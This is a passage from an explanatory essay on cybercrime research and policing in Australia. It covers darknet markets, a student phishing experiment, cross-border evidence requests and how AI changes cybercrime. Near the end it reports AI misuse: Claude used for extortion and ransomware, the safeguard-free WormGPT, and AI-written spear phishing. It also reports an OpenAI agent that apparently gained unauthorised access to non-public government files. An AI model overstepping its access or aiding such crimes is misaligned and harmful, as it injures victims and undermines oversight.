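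That may be true, but a few months of data from one market can only show short-term changes. They also don't show whether a criminal could buy everything needed for a working business. To profit from stolen bank details, for example, somebody has to write or obtain the malware, get it onto people's computers, and turn the stolen details into cash without getting caught.

Other researchers followed eight markets over six years, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. They divided several criminal business models into their components and checked which components were for sale. Most were available to some extent, but buyers had few options and trade was often modest. Cash-out services, which help criminals turn stolen data or accounts into money, had the most listings and earned the most. Much of the remaining revenue came from retail sales to individual consumers rather than from sales between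 criminals.

So a beginner could buy some of the parts of a cybercrime business on a darknet market, but probably not all of them. To get the rest, they would have needed the necessary skills or contacts elsewhere, such as in the closed forums that the Observatory's researchers stayed out of.

### Testing students with fake phishing emails

The spam studies showed what criminals sent, and *Phishing and cybercrime risks in a university student community* (Broadhurst, Skinner and colleagues, 2020) examined who would fall for it. The Observatory recruited ANU students during orientation week in 2017 and sent them fake phishing emails over the following months. It analysed the results for 138 students and counted them as deceived if they clicked on the link.

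Each student received three generic emails, such as a warning that their mailbox was full, and four tailored to the university, such as a notice about exam timetables. The researchers also searched for the students on Facebook and LinkedIn and found enough information on 25 of them to write two personal emails to each. One student who had competed in an athletics championship received an email nominating them for a sports award.

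Students clicked on 27% of the generic emails, 30% of the tailored ones and 34% of the personal ones. The researchers expected this order, but the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. The comparison between generic and personal emails was especially weak because it depended on only 25 students.

The wording and timing of an email may have mattered more than its category. The timetable notice, which arrived during the exam period, was the most successful, but a generic email about unread messages did almost as well. The first "mailbox full" email deceived 34 students and a later one deceived 16, so students may also have been learning during the study.

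The researchers randomly assigned some students to receive four emails over nine months reminding them to watch for scams. These students fell for an average of 2.08 fake emails, against 2.24 for the others, which again was not a significant difference. Both groups were also warned in other ways, because every student had agreed in writing to receive fake emails and anyone who clicked on one went straight to a page explaining the mistake. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of a few extra reminders and doesn't show that warnings are ineffective.

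The results did not support any of the researchers' other predictions either. Women were no more likely than men to be deceived, and students who rated their computer skills highly were no less likely to be deceived than other students. About 90% of the students had said they could spot scams.

The researchers had not set out to test the clearest differences they found. First-year students fell for more emails than later-year students, and international students fell for more than domestic ones. In the researchers' model, international students were expected to fall for about 41% more emails than domestic students at the same stage of study. But only around 22 participants were international students, and the researchers found these patterns after their original predictions failed, so the results need confirming with a new sample.

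The researchers suggest that language difficulties or inexperience made these students more vulnerable. However, they often couldn't tell whether a student had opened an email, so they counted students who never read it as having resisted it. Another possible explanation is therefore that new students read messages from the university more carefully than third-year students do.

The click rates don't transfer easily to the general public. Most participants were under 21, all were volunteers from one university, and they knew fake emails were coming, which should have made them more careful. But the researchers could send messages through the university's mail server and copy its login pages, which would have made their emails more convincing than most real phishing emails.

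Tailored spam can have a high success rate, and Broadhurst and Trivedi later cited the student test as evidence of this, but generic emails did nearly as well and took far less work. The researchers had to look up each student and write the personal emails one by one. This effort was a major drawback of spear phishing before AI could do the writing.

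## How well can states police online crime, and what does AI change?

Police rarely catch people who commit crimes online, and borders are a large part of the reason. A fraudster in one country can use a server in another to reach a victim in a third, but police generally can't search premises or arrest anyone outside their own country.

In *Developments in the global law enforcement of cyber‐crime*, published four years before the grant that led to the Observatory, Broadhurst (2006) argued that many established policing methods had stopped working on cross-border computer crime, even in advanced countries. He also argued that the gap between rich and poor countries gave offenders safe havens. He wanted states to build police forces that could work across borders, and he called for urgent reform of mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state asks another for evidence in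 a criminal case.

Differences between national laws make that process harder, because a state may refuse to help if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, in force since July 2004, is meant to fix this by requiring members to outlaw the same basic offences. It also requires them to preserve computer data quickly when another member asks. Broadhurst and Lennon Chang later assessed Asian countries' laws against the convention in *Cybercrime in Asia* (2013).

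A worldwide treaty took much longer. A proposal failed at the United Nations in 2010 because Russia, China and several developing countries could not agree with the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Union. *Mouse trap*, an article by Cranston from about 2013, quotes Broadhurst as saying a binding treaty was unlikely "any time soon". The General Assembly did not adopt a cybercrime convention until December 2024, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it.

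### How a cross-border case stalls

Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, describes an attempted fraud from August 2025. Callers phoned a bank's help desk and twice impersonated an employee in Melbourne, using the employee's staff number. They obtained colleagues' names, job titles and work phone numbers. The calls were traced to Hong Kong, and voices in the background suggested a call centre or an office.

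The bank reported the case only after seeing news coverage of similar attacks, so police might never have heard about it. Once police have a report, they need to find out who made the calls. A phone company in Hong Kong may have records, but it may delete them after a few weeks or months, so somebody has to ask it to keep them. Australian police couldn't use the Council of Europe's convention to make that request because it doesn't cover Hong Kong.

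To get the records in a form a court will accept, police would normally go through the Attorney-General's Department, which sends a formal request to its counterpart overseas. Officials there check the request against their own law and, if they accept it, may need a court order before the company hands anything over. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Comprehensive Study on Cybercrime* (2013) gave a median response time of 150 days.

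Politics is also an obstacle in this case. In July 2020 the Hong Kong government announced that it was suspending its mutual legal assistance agreement with Australia, after Australia had suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong. Officers can still share leads informally, and a state can agree to help without a treaty, but neither is dependable. Even if the records arrived, they might show only that the callers had used an internet phone service in another country, and police would have to start again there.

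The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that published the case, did not identify the callers. Identifying a suspect wouldn't guarantee a trial, because Australia would still need Hong Kong to hand over the suspect or prosecute locally. Neither government seems likely to spend a year on the case, since the callers apparently got nothing more valuable than a staff list.

Online crime is much easier to police when the evidence is local. In 2011 a man locked a fake bomb around a Sydney schoolgirl's neck and left a ransom note with an email address. Cranston recounts that police traced a login on that account to a library computer north of Sydney, and security footage from the library led to his arrest.

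### Does the risk of arrest deter anyone?

The Observatory's researchers thought the risk of arrest was generally too low to deter cybercriminals much, according to Cranston. Some later work on child sexual abuse suggests an exception. In *Drivers and deterrents of child sexual offending* (2024), Ball, Broadhurst and their co-authors examined 17 threads on a darknet forum for offenders whom police had not detected. Members justified abuse to one another and played down the harm, but concern about being caught by police or found out by family and friends deterred further offending, as did guilt and shame.

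Forum posts can't show how many people stopped. But even an unlikely arrest can frighten someone if it would mean prison and losing their family. An overseas fraudster who expects neither has much less to fear, so the finding probably doesn't carry over to most of the crimes the Observatory studied.

### Enlisting companies and victims

If arrests are slow and rare, much of the work has to fall to people who can block crimes without arresting anyone. In *Crime in Cyberspace*, written in the late 1990s, Grabosky argued that the police could not handle the problem alone and would need resources from outside government. Internet companies can block harmful traffic and banks can stop payments without a treaty.

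A victim's report can also help protect others. In August 2025 several Australian organisations reported attacks by the ransomware group Akira, and the technical evidence pointed to a known flaw in SonicWall products. The Australian Signals Directorate then found almost 1,000 potentially vulnerable devices and about 40 potentially exposed organisations, and published an alert. According to Martin, the agency said attacks declined afterwards. They might have declined anyway, since ransomware groups move on, but the alert took far less time than extraditing a suspect would have.

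The agency sent more than 4,400 such warnings in the year to June 2026, almost 80% more than the year before. They helped victims identify over 360 incidents. The agency doesn't say how many attacks the warnings prevented or how many recipients acted on them. Some recipients may not believe the warnings. British officials found that organisations sometimes mistook genuine warnings for scams, and the Australian agency now invites people to ring its hotline to check.

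The evidence on banks is more mixed. In a national survey by the Australian Institute of Criminology, the share of respondents whose financial accounts had been compromised fell from 17.7% in 2024 to 15.8% in 2025. In *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*, Voce and Morgan (2026) suggest that tighter bank controls may be part of the reason. Over the same period, compromises of other accounts and identity details rose from 4.8% to 5.7%. The banks may have reduced their own losses while criminals turned to other targets, such as phone, health and government accounts, much as darknet vendors moved to another market when police closed theirs.

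### How much crime do Australian authorities see?

The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* records more than 82,000 cybercrime reports for the year, or about one every six minutes. The survey suggests that these reports cover a small part of all cybercrime. Of the 10,593 adults surveyed between May and July 2025, 45.5% had been victims of cybercrime in the previous 12 months. Just over one in ten victims had reported it to police or to ReportCyber, the government's online reporting service.

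Australia has roughly 22 million adults. If the survey is representative, about 10 million of them were victims in a year and about a million made an official report, roughly 12 times the number the agency received. The survey covers a slightly earlier year than the agency's figure, but Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) gives the agency about the same total in both years.

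Some of those million people presumably went to a police station and never entered the agency's count. Others may have misremembered when the crime happened. The survey also used paid online panels rather than a random sample. Voce and Morgan weighted the results to correct for heavy internet use, but people who answer surveys for rewards may differ in other ways. The survey also defined cybercrime broadly: it included abusive messages and counted people as malware victims if their computers showed suspicious symptoms. Correcting for these problems could lower the estimate considerably and still leave most cybercrime out of the official figures.

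Victims most often didn't report incidents because they thought them not serious enough, feared the consequences of reporting, knew little about the process or had little faith in it. Many didn't know they could report. Nearly half of the fraud victims who did report wanted their money back or compensation. Those who recovered any money got back an average of 31% of what they had lost.

The agency also responded to 1,524 cyber security incidents, up from 1,253. Responding to an incident means helping an organisation contain an attack and recover, not finding the attacker, so 1,524 divided by 82,000 is not a clear-up rate. According to Xinhua, 576 of the incidents targeted federal agencies or critical infrastructure and another 383 targeted state governments, large organisations, universities or supply chains. This help therefore goes largely to important institutions, and someone who loses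 $800 to a fake online shop is unlikely to get any.

The rise in incidents doesn't necessarily mean that there were more attacks. The agency itself thinks that better awareness and reporting probably explain it. The survey is a better guide to the trend because it also counts victims who told nobody. These are its estimates after adjusting for differences between the two years' samples:

| Share of respondents who were victims in the past year | 2024 | 2025 |
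|---|---|---|
| Any cybercrime | 47.8% | 45.1% |
| Online abuse and harassment | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Identity crime and misuse | 22.1% | 20.4% |
| Online fraud and scams | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| Ransomware that visibly disrupted a device | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Cybercrime overall became slightly less common, while fraud and ransomware became more common. These are among the crimes AI might be expected to help criminals with most, but the survey's questions don't show whether it did. The largest group of frauds involved online buying and selling, a kind of fraud criminals already committed before AI. Only 0.5% of respondents said someone had made fake photos or videos of them.

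### From forecasts to cases

The Observatory published its own report, *Artificial Intelligence and Crime*, in 2019, when researchers had few real cases to study. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the academic literature and relied heavily on experiments. In one, two researchers used machine learning to write phishing messages for social media users, drawing on each person's profile and past behaviour. King and colleagues considered this kind of deception plausible but found no real-world evidence of it. They also searched three darknet markets (Dream, Wall Street and Silk Road 3.1) for AI crime services and found none, though they warned that sellers might be using other names or more specialised markets.

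In its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a criminal who had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It also described a seller who had used Claude to develop ransomware and was offering it on internet forums for US$400 to US$1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built working malware without Claude.

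By October 2026 Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, was calling AI "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape". The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) carried the warning overseas. The report Marles was introducing is more restrained. As Martin points out, it acknowledges that AI has not introduced new kinds of threat, and it contains no data directly linking AI to faster attacks.

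### Does AI replace skill?

The earlier research on darknet markets found that a beginner could buy some parts of a cybercrime business but probably not all of them. AI can now supply some of the missing skill as well as a finished product. Buyers who couldn't get malware to work used to need a patient seller or a knowledgeable friend, but now they can ask an AI model for help.

However, those buyers needed a way to cash out as well as software, and AI can't easily replace someone willing to receive stolen money in their own bank account. AI should therefore increase the number of people who can attempt an attack by more than the number who can profit from one. Tracing stolen money should also remain useful to police even if writing malware becomes trivial.

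### Does tailored deception work better?

The Observatory's small test on students could not settle this. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 participants into groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. Of those sent a generic email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient, 54% for emails that AI had researched and written by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and improved.

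These percentages are rough because each group had about 25 people. The gap between generic and tailored emails is large enough to be convincing, but its size depends on how good the generic emails were. The Observatory's generic emails fooled students 27% of the time, more than twice the rate for the generic emails Heiding and colleagues used, so Heiding and colleagues may have compared their tailored emails with fairly poor spam.

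More importantly, AI did about as well as the experts. Automation removes most of the labour that once made tailored emails impractical on a large scale, so a tailored email could now be worth sending even if it were only slightly more effective than a generic one.

### Can police close an AI supplier?

In 2023 criminals began selling access to WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safeguards, built on a freely available model called GPT-J. Its creator closed it that August after journalists publicised it. Other sellers began using the name, and in 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer versions. One ran on Grok, a commercial model from xAI, and the other on Mixtral, which anyone can download.

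This seems similar to what happened with the darknet markets, where new sites replaced the ones that closed. The evidence here is weaker, though, because nobody followed WormGPT's customers from one service to the next the way researchers followed darknet vendors.

The two newer versions would also need different responses. The company behind a commercial model can cut off a customer who misuses it, and may hold the customer's payment details and a record of their requests. In that respect police are better placed than they were with a darknet vendor, if the company looks for misuse and reports it. But the customer can open another account or switch companies, so displacement is still likely.

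Police can arrest someone who sells access to a downloadable AI model and seize the server, but they can't recall the copies, which keep working even if the publisher withdraws the model. A criminal who runs a copy privately doesn't need a seller, and no company monitors how they use it. Darknet vendors are more exposed to policing because they depend on a market's operators, and they lose time and reputation when police close it, even if they come back.

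Police can still go after what such a criminal can't copy, like bank accounts and the people who move the money. Developers have to decide whether a model is safe before they release it, because it can't be seized afterwards.

### The race to fix software

AI can also find flaws in software, which helps attackers or defenders, depending on who finds them first. The Australian Signals Directorate warned in its 2026 report that defenders once had months to install a fix and now have days or even hours. In May the agency alerted 340 organisations to flaws in cPanel, a program for managing websites, which led to more than 60 incidents being confirmed.

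Even when defenders find a flaw first, the published fix gives attackers a good idea of what was wrong, and every site that hasn't installed it remains exposed. Large organisations can take a site offline while they fix it, but a small business may not know what software its website runs on.

This is mostly a problem of maintenance, in which police have little role. According to the survey, fewer Australians were using antivirus software or firewalls in 2025 than a year earlier, although Voce and Morgan note that some may be relying on protection built into newer devices.

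### Crimes without a criminal

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a government Medicare statistics portal in June. Martin notes that security researchers have questioned Albanese's account. If it is accurate, a person who did the same thing deliberately might well have committed an offence, but it isn't clear that anyone intended the agent to do this.

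King and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty. Serious crimes usually require both a criminal act and a guilty mind, and an AI system can separate the two. If someone tells an AI agent to break into a computer, the law can treat the agent as that person's tool. If nobody did, prosecutors might have to show that the developer or user was reckless or negligent and that the break-in was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. That is hard to prove when even the developer can't fully predict the system's behaviour.

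In one way, these cases should be easier to investigate than the call from Hong Kong, because the company that runs the agent is usually known and has records of what the agent did. But police would need to understand those records, and they would depend on the company under investigation to provide them.
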